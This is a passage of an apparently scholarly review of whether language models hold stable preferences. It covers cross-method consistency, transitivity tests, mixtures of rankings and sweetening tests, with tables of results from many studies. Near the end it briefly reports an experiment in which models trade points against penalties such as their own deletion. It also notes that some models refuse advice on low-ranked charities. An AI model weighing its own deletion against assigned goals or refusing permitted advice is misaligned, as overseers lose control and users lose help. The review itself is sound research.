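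The values a model gives for two options should agree with its answer about what price change would make them equally attractive. Suppose a model says that the user would pay up to $400 for a morning flight and up to $340 for an evening one, and the tickets cost $360 and $320. The morning flight is then worth $40 more than its price and the evening flight $20 more, so the evening flight would have to be $20 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model instead says that the evening flight could cost $10 more and still be as attractive as the morning one, its two answers imply preferences for different flights.

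Ford and colleagues made 48 such comparisons for each model, with 15 calls for every question. The table's middle column gives the share of comparisons in which the two methods produced significantly different values, and the last column gives the share in which they clearly favoured different offers.

| Model | Different values | Different offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 12.5% |
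| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 65% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 42% | 2% |

Changing the question rarely changed which offer the models favoured, but it often changed the dollar values they gave. In Buchanan and Foster's work on portfolio choices, the order of preferences was likewise fairly stable, but their strength was unstable.

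The answers agreed better when Ford and colleagues used only the question about pairs. They compared a direct answer for two offers with the sum of two answers that linked those offers through a third. The preferred offer differed in at most 4% of these comparisons. Qwen's values differed significantly in 6 of 96 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance.

The two questions have nearly the same content, but only the question about pairs mentions prices, and a model could take a high price as a sign of quality. The test also assumes that each dollar spent reduces the user's satisfaction by the same amount, which ignores tight budgets. Because the models were estimating someone else's preferences, the results show that they do not work from one fixed estimate of what the user would pay, which is weaker than showing that they have no preferences of their own.

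### Changes that give the model a reason

*Alignment Revisited* compares models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in concrete cases. The rate at which models endorsed a principle in general differed from the rate at which they followed it in the concrete cases by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For example, a model might endorse a principle in nine out of ten paraphrases of the general question but follow it in just over half of the cases.

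Many of these cases change the content of the question. One general question asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, while in the concrete version a car must hit two people to avoid five. Someone who accepts such a trade only when it saves at least four more people than it kills would say yes to the first and no to the second. Another general question asks whether people in general put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the concrete version, the model is told that it is Peter and asked whether it likes Veronica or Flora. A model with perfectly stable preferences could answer the two versions differently, so the average is weak evidence about whether preferences exist before the question.

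The values a model appears to hold may also depend on the length of its answers. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave ten small open-weight models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should disclose her health status. They inferred how much each model favoured values like honesty and privacy from its short decisions. They also asked each model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that supported its most preferred values, and inferred its values from the order. The two sets of values correlated only weakly, though somewhat more strongly in models further trained as assistants.

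The dilemmas stayed the same, but the measure changed along with the length. A model might decide in favour of honesty and still open with an argument about privacy. Noise also limits how well two measures can agree. If r<sub>S</sub> and r<sub>L</sub> are the correlations of the short and long measures with repeats of themselves, the expected correlation between them is at most

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_S\,r_L}$$

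If short answers have a reliability of r<sub>S</sub> = 0.8 and long answers r<sub>L</sub> = 0.5, even a model with one fixed set of values would show a correlation of only 0.63 between them. Nair and Wang found that repeated long answers from OLMo 7B agreed poorly with one another, and suggest that this may explain the model's weak correlation between short and long answers. However, the values inferred from 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than with those inferred from 5, although the method of inference was the same.

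Some preferences persist when a model is given a different goal. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) had six models plan a story by choosing 20 requirements from a shuffled list of 200, divided equally among style, events, characters and setting. The models chose requirements about style 1.78 times as often as those about events. Compared with a basic instruction, an instruction to be creative reduced choices about events by 19% and characters by 29%, and raised those about setting by 36%. A model with stable tastes might well make such changes when given a new goal. The share for style did not change significantly, which is some evidence that the preference for style doesn't depend on the goal stated in the prompt.

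### Agreement between methods

A systematic pattern of choices within a single format doesn't refute the sceptic's view, though agreement between different methods is harder to explain away. For example, Wang and colleagues found that models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The nature of the task clearly matters, but a sceptic can say that the model constructs its answer from the description of the task.

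In the wording checks by Mazeika and colleagues, the content stayed fixed and the rankings still agreed closely, which counts against the view that wording determines everything. But close pairs can reverse despite a high correlation, and a simple formula gives an idea of how many. If two sets of scores have a joint normal distribution and a correlation of r, the share of pairs that they rank in opposite orders is

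$$\frac{\arccos r}{\pi}$$

If two sets of scores for 500 outcomes have a correlation of 0.95, 10% of the pairs, or about 12,600, reverse order between them. Two outcomes a tenth of a standard deviation apart in the first set have a 41% chance of reversing in the second, compared with less than 2% for outcomes a full standard deviation apart. Some reversals would come from noise in the fitted scores rather than from wording.

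Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested a larger change of method. Five models from two unnamed companies chose between all pairs of 72 possible donation recipients and, in separate conversations, ranked 36 of them in a single answer. The ranking from the pairwise choices correlated with the single-answer ranking at 0.91 to 0.92 in every model. This agreement did not come from a habit of listing names in one order, because when asked to rank the names alphabetically, the models did so almost perfectly, and the result was unrelated to their preferences.

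The models' preferences also predicted their advice. When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the recommendations correlated with the preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to advise on entities they ranked low.

This is strong evidence against the view that each question creates its own ranking, because no conversation contained the answers from another. But the donation questions resemble the preference questions, and a model that had simply learned which charities people admire could answer both the same way. Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect learned associations, not the deliberate pursuit of a goal. Such associations would still exist before the question is asked and influence answers to many different questions, which is enough to contradict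 the sceptic.

The effects were much weaker on tasks other than making recommendations. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn a donation for a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, by less than one percentage point, one showed the reverse, and two showed no clear effect. On harder tasks where the models could use software tools, preferences made no detectable difference, but that test used only ten entities and could have missed a small effect.

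### Preferences inferred from medical decisions

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' decisions with the priorities they reported. The models read medical cases and either diagnosed an illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. In separate conversations, they estimated the probability that the patient was ill.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.3 for deferring. If p is the probability of illness, diagnosing it has an expected penalty of 1 − p, and ruling it out has an expected penalty of 4p. A model that minimises the expected penalty will diagnose the illness if p is above 70%, rule it out if p is below 7.5%, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues used a random utility model to infer the penalties that best explained the models' decisions, given the probabilities.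 They also asked the models directly which penalties they would use. The table shows how many decisions each set of penalties explains.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when the prompt includes the model's own probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
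| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The comparison favours the fitted costs, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match the decisions and because some models deferred almost every time, which is easy to fit. Even so, a model's report explained as little as a quarter of what it did, so asking a model about its priorities and watching its decisions are not interchangeable.

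When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, the costs fitted under the original prompt helped predict how much the models' decisions would improve. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.56. This would be surprising if the fitted costs were only a product of the original question.

But the costs changed when the prompt included a probability of illness. A new probability can justify a different decision, but on its face it shouldn't change how bad a missed illness is compared with a false alarm or a deferral. The models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen, even when the probability was their own earlier estimate. When Yamin and colleagues supplied the true probability and assumed that the costs stayed fixed, their predictions of the improvement correlated at −0.26 with the actual improvement. The correlation was 0.75 when they used the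 costs fitted to the new decisions.

One possible explanation is that a stated probability makes a case look less uncertain and so removes a good reason to defer. The model could then be weighing errors the same way throughout, and the fitted penalty for deferring would have included the value of being cautious about an unreliable estimate. The formula has no separate term for that caution, so these data can't distinguish this explanation from a change in the model's priorities.

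## Whether one ranking plus noise can produce the observed inconsistencies

A model with a single ranking can contradict itself because of noise, but only in certain patterns. If it chooses a parrot over a kayak 70% of the time and the kayak over a lamp 60% of the time, those rates limit how often it can choose the lamp over the parrot. Researchers don't need to know the scores behind the choices to check whether a language model stays within these limits.

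### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Suppose a model chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time. Three conditions limit how often it may choose x over z:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires a rate of at least 50%.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires at least the smaller of the two other rates.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least the larger of them.

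For the parrot and the lamp, the minimum is therefore 50%, 60% or 70%, depending on the condition. A rate of 65% would violate only the strong condition, while 45% would violate all three, and the model's majority choices would form a cycle.

Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that the standard Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models satisfy the strong condition. They do so because their noise is the same for every option, which means a choice rate depends only on the difference between two scores. If x scores higher than y and y scores higher than z, the difference between x and z is the sum of the other two differences, so it is at least as large as either.

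This reasoning fails if some options are noisier than others. Take a Thurstone model in which x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 5. It chooses x over y nearly 100% of the time, y over z 58% of the time, and x over z 66% of the time. Strong transitivity would require it to choose x over z nearly 100% of the time, but z varies so much that it often beats both x and y.

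The same model can't produce a majority cycle. The difference between two normal variables is symmetric around the difference between their means, so the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time. Other kinds of noise can produce cycles, as *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) illustrates with dice. For example, let the parrot's value be 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, the kayak's 1, 6 or 8, and the lamp's 3, 5 or 7. The parrot then beats the kayak, the kayak beats the lamp, and the lamp beats the parrot, each 56% of the time.

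| Model | Always satisfies weak transitivity | Always satisfies strong transitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | yes | yes |
| Thurstone, equal variances | yes | yes |
| Thurstone, unequal variances | yes | no |
| Independent noise of any shape | no | no |
| Mixture of several rankings | no | no |

A majority cycle, which violates weak transitivity, is therefore much stronger evidence against one noisy ranking than a violation of strong transitivity is. According to a review cited in *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, people also often violate strong transitivity, but there is little evidence that they violate weak transitivity.

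### A test on seven open-weight models

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a single ranking cannot explain language models' choices. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks, each with 50 items: choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the city with the larger population, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The models saw all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and under four wordings. For the jokes, two of the four wordings cast the model as a comedian.

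The researchers ordered the items by their average win rate. For every set of three items, they measured how far the rate of choosing the top item over the bottom one fell below the minimum that strong transitivity requires. They averaged these shortfalls, counting sets with no shortfall as zero.

Random sampling produces some shortfall even if strong transitivity holds, so Chawla and colleagues simulated how much would appear if the models had one ranking. They fitted a curve that converts the gap between two items' average win rates into a choice rate, requiring only that the rate never fall as the gap grows. They then drew 1,000 sets of choices from the curve. The models' shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated shortfall in nearly all cases.

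Mixing wordings or orders could have caused this, so the researchers repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The shortfall was still significantly larger than in the simulations, by a median of between 0.02 percentage points (Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations) and 9.2 points (OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas).

### Other causes of the same violations

These results rule out a single ranking with the same noise for every item, but they don't rule out a single ranking with noise that differs between items. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a separate variance for each outcome, so their model can violate strong transitivity, and this test does not reject it.

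Keeping the order fixed also doesn't remove the effect of position. Suppose a model's scores are 0 for the parrot, 1.5 for the kayak and 3 for the lamp, and it has a pull of 3 towards the first option. If the parrot always comes before the kayak and the lamp, and the kayak before the lamp, the model makes these choices:

| Choice | Listed in this order | Average over both orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
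| Parrot over kayak | 82% | 41% |
| Kayak over lamp | 82% | 41% |
| Parrot over lamp | 50% | 25% |

In the fixed order, strong transitivity would require the parrot to beat the lamp at least 82% of the time. The averages satisfy strong transitivity, with the lamp ranked first. So the combined data that Chawla and colleagues used can rule out a constant position effect, but mix four wordings. The data for a single wording and order avoid that problem but are subject to the position effect. Averaging both orders within each wording would avoid both problems.

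Labels are another possible cause of the inconsistencies. Chawla and colleagues labelled the items with random letters, but their published algorithm draws the two letters once for each pair and keeps them for every wording, order and repetition. If a model tends to choose "A" over "Q", this adds a constant bias to that pair's results that repetition doesn't average out. A strong enough preference for some letters could create majority cycles.

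In one of their examples, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Normally distributed noise cannot produce such a cycle, though a preference for certain letters might.

### A mixture of rankings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself. Three rankings are enough to produce a cycle. Suppose a model is equally likely to use each of these:

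- parrot, kayak, lamp
- kayak, lamp, parrot
- lamp, parrot, kayak

The parrot is above the kayak in two of the three rankings, the kayak above the lamp in two, and the lamp above the parrot in two, so each beats the next 67% of the time. Voting theorists have long known that majority votes can cycle this way even if every voter is consistent.

In the statistical version, every choice begins with a random draw of ranking k, which has probability π<sub>k</sub>. The model then tosses a fair coin with probability α<sub>k</sub>, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry rule with that ranking's scores:

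$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(u_{kx}-u_{ky})}}\right]$$

The fit allows up to five rankings. Chawla and colleagues summarise the rankings' weights as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. With weights of 90% and 10%, it is about 1.4.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
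| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

The highest values are the least reliable. A value of 4.9 means that the fit gave almost equal weight to five rankings, the maximum allowed. In tests on simulated data, the method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five. The fits for DeepSeek and OLMo on jokes also failed the researchers' convergence checks.

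In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit produced a single ranking, yet the choices still violated strong transitivity by more than sampling noise allows. The clearest case is OLMo's choices between half-lives, with an excess shortfall of 7.7 points, one of the largest in the study. Something other than a mixture of rankings, such as unequal noise, position or letters, must cause these violations, and it could also contribute to those in the other 20 combinations.

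### Whether the extra rankings predict anything

Better evidence for the mixture comes from predicting choices on new pairs. Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the choices in each group using models fitted to the other four. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without coin tosses. Random letters can't explain an improvement, because the letters for one pair carry no information about another pair.

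The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. The paper's explanation is that the fits for jokes and city populations contain close to one ranking, but its table lists more than two rankings for city populations in four of the seven models. These additional rankings seem to describe the observed choices without helping much to predict new ones.

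The comparison also lacks a Thurstone model with a separate variance for each item. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, the mixture places Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two rankings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the main ranking. A single ranking in which Denver's score varies widely would produce similar choices. If such a model predicted new pairs as well as the mixture did, there would be no need to assume several rankings.

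A city has only one population, so the rankings for this task can't reflect different values. Chawla and colleagues attribute them to persistent confusion about particular items, and they explain the rankings for half-lives the same way. They interpret the rankings for moral dilemmas as competing values, but they use the same statistical method there, and it can't distinguish competing values from persistent confusion.

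They also fitted the mixture to people's answers to the moral dilemmas, which are more likely to reflect different values because they come from many people. The largest group of answers, 59%, protected children and pregnant women, while another 26% favoured people of high status who were crossing legally. Gemma 4 31B had one ranking, which resembled the largest group's. Gemma 3 12B had about two, and neither matched a recognisable set of values. One protected pregnant women but sacrificed children in strollers.

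### How often majority choices form cycles

Buchanan and Foster found few majority cycles in choices between portfolios, so cycles are not inevitable. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober looked for cycles in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (2026), using gambles that earlier researchers had designed to provoke them in people. One set of five gambles runs in equal steps from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will choose the larger prize when two gambles are next to each other in the set, but may choose the better chance of winning when they are far apart.

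Song and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models on five such sets in six formats. They read the probabilities of the two answers directly, so there was no sampling noise, and averaged them over both orders. In 6,000 triples of gambles they found 330 cycles, or 5.5%. Of these, 222 followed the pattern above and 108 went the other way. This imbalance suggests that some models apply a rule that ignores small differences, which is neither a noisy ranking nor a mixture of rankings.

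Many of these cycles may be slight. Few of the models ever met a stricter standard that replaces 50% with 75%, so many averages were probably close to even. A small irregularity in the position effect can reverse a majority that narrow. Position effects also make even splits common in language models, and statistical tests have trouble with even splits. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) notes that the theory behind earlier tests assumes no split is even.

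Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, seem to find the opposite. They asked eight language models which film they preferred in pairs drawn from 200 films, and found cycles in 3.8% to 12.7% of triples. Choices simulated from a Bradley–Terry model formed cycles in 16.1% to 19.9% of triples, so Jee and Shaw concluded that the language models were more coherent than Bradley–Terry assumes.

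But that standard is easy to meet, because the simulation added random noise to every choice, while the models ran at temperature 0 and repeated their majority answer at least 96% of the time on average. A single ranking with so little noise would produce few cycles. The films appeared in random order, so position effects may cause some of the remaining cycles, and the result doesn't distinguish one ranking from several.

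### Rankings of moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested both ideas on choices between moral wrongs. Models compared short descriptions of violations of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. For example, a model had to say whether it is worse for a teacher to hit a student's hand with a ruler or for a tenant to bribe a landlord. Six blocks of descriptions ran from most to least severe, and each block contained all 21 pairs of principles.

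Five models answered without reasoning first: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. With six blocks and two presentation orders, this gave 60 sets of choices. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly and checked each set against three models of choice:

| Model of choice | What it requires | Sets that satisfy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
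| One ranking, loose | every pair follows the ranking at least 50% of the time | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, strict | every pair follows the ranking at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of rankings | some weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings gives all 21 probabilities | 13 of 60 |

The loose model's 36 sets are far more than chance would produce. If a fair coin toss decided every majority, only 0.24% of sets would be consistent with a ranking.

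The mixture model is harder to satisfy than it may seem. Any ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z, so the three rates must obey

$$P(x \text{ over } y)+P(y \text{ over } z)-P(x \text{ over } z)\le 1$$

Suppose a model chooses A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% of the time, and A over C 90% of the time. These rates violate the mixture model, although they follow one ranking almost perfectly. Some sets satisfied the strict single-ranking model but failed the mixture model. Rates of 60%, 60% and 40% for the same pairs satisfy the mixture model even though the majority choices form a cycle. Answers near 50% also satisfy it easily, and Song and colleagues found that raising the temperature made more models pass for this reason.

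Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models with independent noise count as mixtures of rankings, because each draw of the noise puts the options in some order. The 47 sets that failed therefore appear to rule out those models too. But the earlier example of a ranking with a constant position effect also fails, since 82% plus 82% minus 50% is 114%, which is above 100%. A failure in data from a single presentation order may therefore come from position.

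Position can also make a language model appear consistent. If the principles always appeared in the same sequence, a language model that always chose the first option would satisfy all three models of choice, and its apparent ranking would just be that sequence. Something like this may have happened with Gemini in the fifth block, where reversing the presentation order also reversed its ranking of the seven principles, except that two neighbours swapped places. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, the two orders gave different rankings or different violations.

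When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all blocks and orders, four of the five models satisfied both the loose single-ranking model and the mixture model. All four ranked violations of physical care worst and violations of loyalty least bad. The researchers call this an artefact of averaging and say the average rankings match no individual set. That is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but in their table GPT-5.2 gives its average ranking in both orders of the fourth block. Because they averaged over blocks and orders together, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing position effects and how much from combining different descriptions.

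### Several rankings and gaps in preferences

A mixture of rankings resembles the set of utility functions that describes incomplete preferences. Suppose a model answers half the time as the homebody and half as the adventurer. It chooses the parrot over the kayak in 50% of calls, whether or not the parrot comes with $100, but it always chooses the parrot with $100 over the parrot alone. A model that had a preferential gap between the parrot and the kayak, and settled the choice by a coin toss, would choose each option at the same rates.

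But in a mixture, the model has a complete ranking each time it chooses, and only the ranking varies. With incomplete preferences, it has no ranking of the parrot against the kayak, and the theory does not predict how often it will choose either one. A mixture that fits the frequencies therefore doesn't show a gap in the model's preferences. The fitted rankings may reflect confusion, as with Denver, or they may differ so little that $100 would settle the choice in all of them.

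The moral dilemmas that Chawla and colleagues used could provide more direct evidence. Each item combines a type of pedestrian with a crossing signal, so some items differ only in whether the pedestrian is crossing legally. If a model reliably spares the legal crosser over the illegal one, but is equally undecided when either is paired with someone else, its choices have the pattern that a gap would produce.

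## Whether improving an option changes the choice

A change of crossing signal is a single improvement, and it may fail to change a choice only because it is too small. A stronger version of the sweetening test improves one option in many small steps and leaves the other unchanged. In a choice between a car and a sum of money, for example, an indifferent model should switch to the money at a single sum. A model with a preferential gap might stay undecided at every sum from $2,000 to $5,000, even though it prefers the larger of any two sums when comparing them directly.

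### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how a model's choices between the money and the car should change as the sum rises. The middle column averages the choices over both orders at temperature 0. The last column gives the log-odds of choosing the money, with the effect of position removed.

| Explanation | Share choosing the money at temperature 0 | Log-odds without position |
| --- | --- | --- |
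| One ranking with an exact tie and no noise | jumps from 0% to 100% at one sum | jump at the same sum |
| One ranking with noise | jumps from 0% to 100% at one sum | rise smoothly |
| One ranking with noise and a strong position bias | 0%, then 50% over a range of sums, then 100% | rise smoothly, even within that range |
| A gap that position settles | 0%, then 50% over a range of sums, then 100% | stay at zero within that range |

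At temperature 0, a strong position bias and a gap look the same. But if the cause is a position bias, a researcher can see in the scores for "A" and "B" that the model leans increasingly towards the money while its average stays at 50%.

A mixture of rankings can also produce a range of sums over which the choice rate stays level. If a model values the car at $2,000 in half its calls and at $5,000 in the other half, it will choose the money about half the time at any sum in between. Separating the results by order distinguishes this from a gap in which the model chooses by position. The mixture gives about 50% in each order, while choosing by position gives nearly 100% in one and nearly 0% in the other.

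If the question creates the answer, we would expect the switching point to move when the wording changes, but we can't firmly predict the curve under a single wording.

The probability of choosing an option can also rise smoothly but too slowly to notice as the option improves. Buchanan and Foster's fitted values for portfolio choices imply that increasing one portfolio's expected return from 10% to 11%, with the same risk, would raise the probability of choosing it from 50% to about 80% in Gemma 4 31B but only to about 51% in Llama 3.1 8B. A researcher sampling answers would need more than 30,000 calls at each return to detect the change in Llama. With 100 calls, she would probably miss it and might wrongly conclude that there is a gap.

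### A hundred ladders of seven steps

For *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar collected much of the data that such a test needs. They took outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. Their research group, MINT Lab, shows one ladder on its *Incoherent Values?* website. The fourth step is the original statement that a human is happy for ten minutes, the lowest is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

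GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders by comparing their steps in pairs, ranking all seven steps at once, and judging whether each step changed only the intended property. Ajayi and colleagues kept the 100 ladders that passed all three checks.

The models compared every step with 30 fixed rivals, such as saving one alligator from death. Each pair came up 20 times at temperature 0, ten times in each order. For each ladder and rival, the pooled answers give a curve showing how often the model chose the ladder statement at each of the seven steps. There are 3,000 curves per model. The main measure, strict monotonicity, is the share of curves that never fall from one step to the next. It averaged 59.5% across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

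The models also compared the steps of each ladder directly with one another. The last column of the table shows how many curves had a significant upward trend in a standard test.

| Model | Chose the better step directly | Curves that never fall | Curves that rise significantly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning | 98.5% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
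| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no reasoning | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |

With reasoning, Opus 4.6 picked the better of two steps 98.2% of the time, yet a fifth of its curves fell at some point. Errors in ranking the steps therefore don't explain most of the falls. The 98.2% covers all 21 pairs of steps, including easy ones, but even if every mistake involved neighbouring steps, Opus would have ranked neighbours correctly about 94% of the time.

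Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models' values are much less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues claimed, and that reasoning helps more than model size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning.

### Why the failures are not gaps

Strict monotonicity can't detect a gap, because a level curve passes. A model that always answered "A" would have a rate of 50% at every step of every curve and would score 100%.

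Level curves seem to be common in Opus, the model with the highest score. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves never fell but only 58.0% rose significantly, so at least 22% neither fell nor rose significantly. These curves must have stayed level or risen only slightly, because the trend test is lenient. It treats repeated calls as independent, so if all ten calls in each order give the same answer, a curve that stays at 50% for six steps and reaches 100% at the seventh counts as a significant rise.

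In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning made curves less likely to fall, but it also made them 9 to 12 percentage points less likely to rise significantly. Part of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from curves becoming flatter.

Even these level curves are evidence of gaps only if they stay near 50%. A curve that stays at 0% or 100% usually means the rival is much better or much worse than everything on the ladder. Ajayi and colleagues report that most choices were decisive, with rates near 0% or 100%, so many of the level curves are probably of this kind. The steps also mattered for most ladders, since knowing the step significantly improved predictions of new choices in 95.1% of ladder-model combinations.

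The falls show a real inconsistency, but the strict monotonicity test may make it look larger than it is, because a curve fails if it falls at any of its six steps. If a model's rate rose or held steady at 95% of steps, and the steps were independent, only 74% of its curves would pass. By the same calculation, the 41.3% pass rate for GPT-5.4 without reasoning corresponds to falls at about 14% of steps, and the 80.1% for Opus with reasoning to falls at about 4%.

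A model can also choose an option less often after it is improved without its preferences forming a cycle. If the rate at which the model picks the option over a rival drops from 95% to 90%, the model still prefers both versions to the rival. A majority cycle requires the better version to lose to a rival that the worse version beats.

Asking the question 20 times does little to show how serious a fall in the curve is. At temperature 0, most of the calls repeat the same two answers, one for each order, so they can't average out oddities in a statement's wording. When position decides a choice, a slight change in the model's leaning can flip one of those answers and move the curve by 50 percentage points.

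Flaws in the ladders could produce such oddities. GPT-5.5 confidently classified only 9 of the 146 ladders as changing just the intended property at every step. Ajayi and colleagues also kept ladders with an inconclusive result, so at least 91 of the final 100 were inconclusive. The steps also differ in style. The original fourth step, "A human is happy for ten minutes", is much shorter than the versions Opus wrote around it. When GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared this ladder with saving an alligator, the rate at which it chose the human's happiness fell between the third and fourth steps, and again at the top. If falls in other ladders also cluster at the fourth step, the difference in style is a likely cause.

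Ties also matter for the lowest score, 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, a model not trained to act as an assistant. Ajayi and colleagues scored this model from its token probabilities, which almost never tie exactly, so even a tiny dip in a nearly level curve counts as a failure. A significant upward trend appeared in 87.4% of its curves, one of the highest shares in the study. These details complicate MINT Lab's reading of the low score as strong support for the view that models without assistant training are a blend of many characters.

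A reanalysis could look for gaps directly by taking the curves where the ladder statement clearly loses at the low steps and clearly wins at the high ones, then counting the steps in between that stay at 50%. Exact indifference can explain only one of these steps, because the model prefers the next step up. The best ladders to start with are the 72 on which Opus, with reasoning, chose the better step in every direct comparison.

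If many curves stayed at 50% for two or more steps, exact indifference would explain them poorly, but a gap or a position bias still could. If few did, that would be evidence against wide gaps, at least for these topics. The records for models with reasoning include the answers in each order, so a researcher could also check whether a 50% rate comes from position bias or from mixed answers within each order.

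### Experiments that come close

No published study seems to have looked for gaps in a language model's preferences by improving one option step by step, but several have improved or worsened one option while keeping the alternative fixed.

Buchanan and Foster tested continuity by gradually changing a portfolio from one that a model liked less than a reference portfolio to one that it liked more. After correction for position, the log-odds crossed zero on the tested paths in all twelve models, and the researchers describe the movement as smooth and monotone. This is some evidence against wide gaps between return and risk. The perfect scores add little to that evidence, because a model passes if its log-odds are below zero at one point and above zero at another, even if the curve has a long flat stretch in between.

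Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had models choose between a standard and a premium version of products such as a chef's knife. They raised the premium price in ten steps of about 8% until it doubled, and used both orders. They could read the scores for both answers in ten of their twelve models. In all ten, a higher price made the premium version less attractive and higher quality made it more attractive. Doubling the price ratio lowered the share of premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling the quality ratio raised it by 44 points.

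These averages show that models respond to improvements, but the analysis fits a single slope across many products, which would hide any range where improving a particular product didn't change the choice. Fitting a separate curve for each product would come close to a sweetening test. A full test would also need a direct choice between two prices for the same knife, where a model would presumably take the lower one.

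Level curves are harder to interpret in *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025). Eight models picked 1, 2 or 3 and won that many points. In most versions of the game, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as deletion of the model, at one of 11 levels of severity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sharply away from 3 between levels 4 and 5 of the deletion penalty, as expected from a single ranking. But 26 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario showed no detectable trade-off. In those cases, the model may have cared more about the points than about any level of the penalty. The experiment also didn't include direct comparisons between levels, so its results can't show gaps.

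*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing this. Six models decided for a user whether to accept a payment for an inconvenience, such as waiting an extra hour for an appointment. The payment rose from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps of about 10%, with five calls at temperature 1 at each amount. Most models switched sharply from "No" to "Yes" as the payment rose. For the hour's wait, Llama 3.3 70B switched at about €0.96, GPT-4o at about €5.32 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about €11.09.

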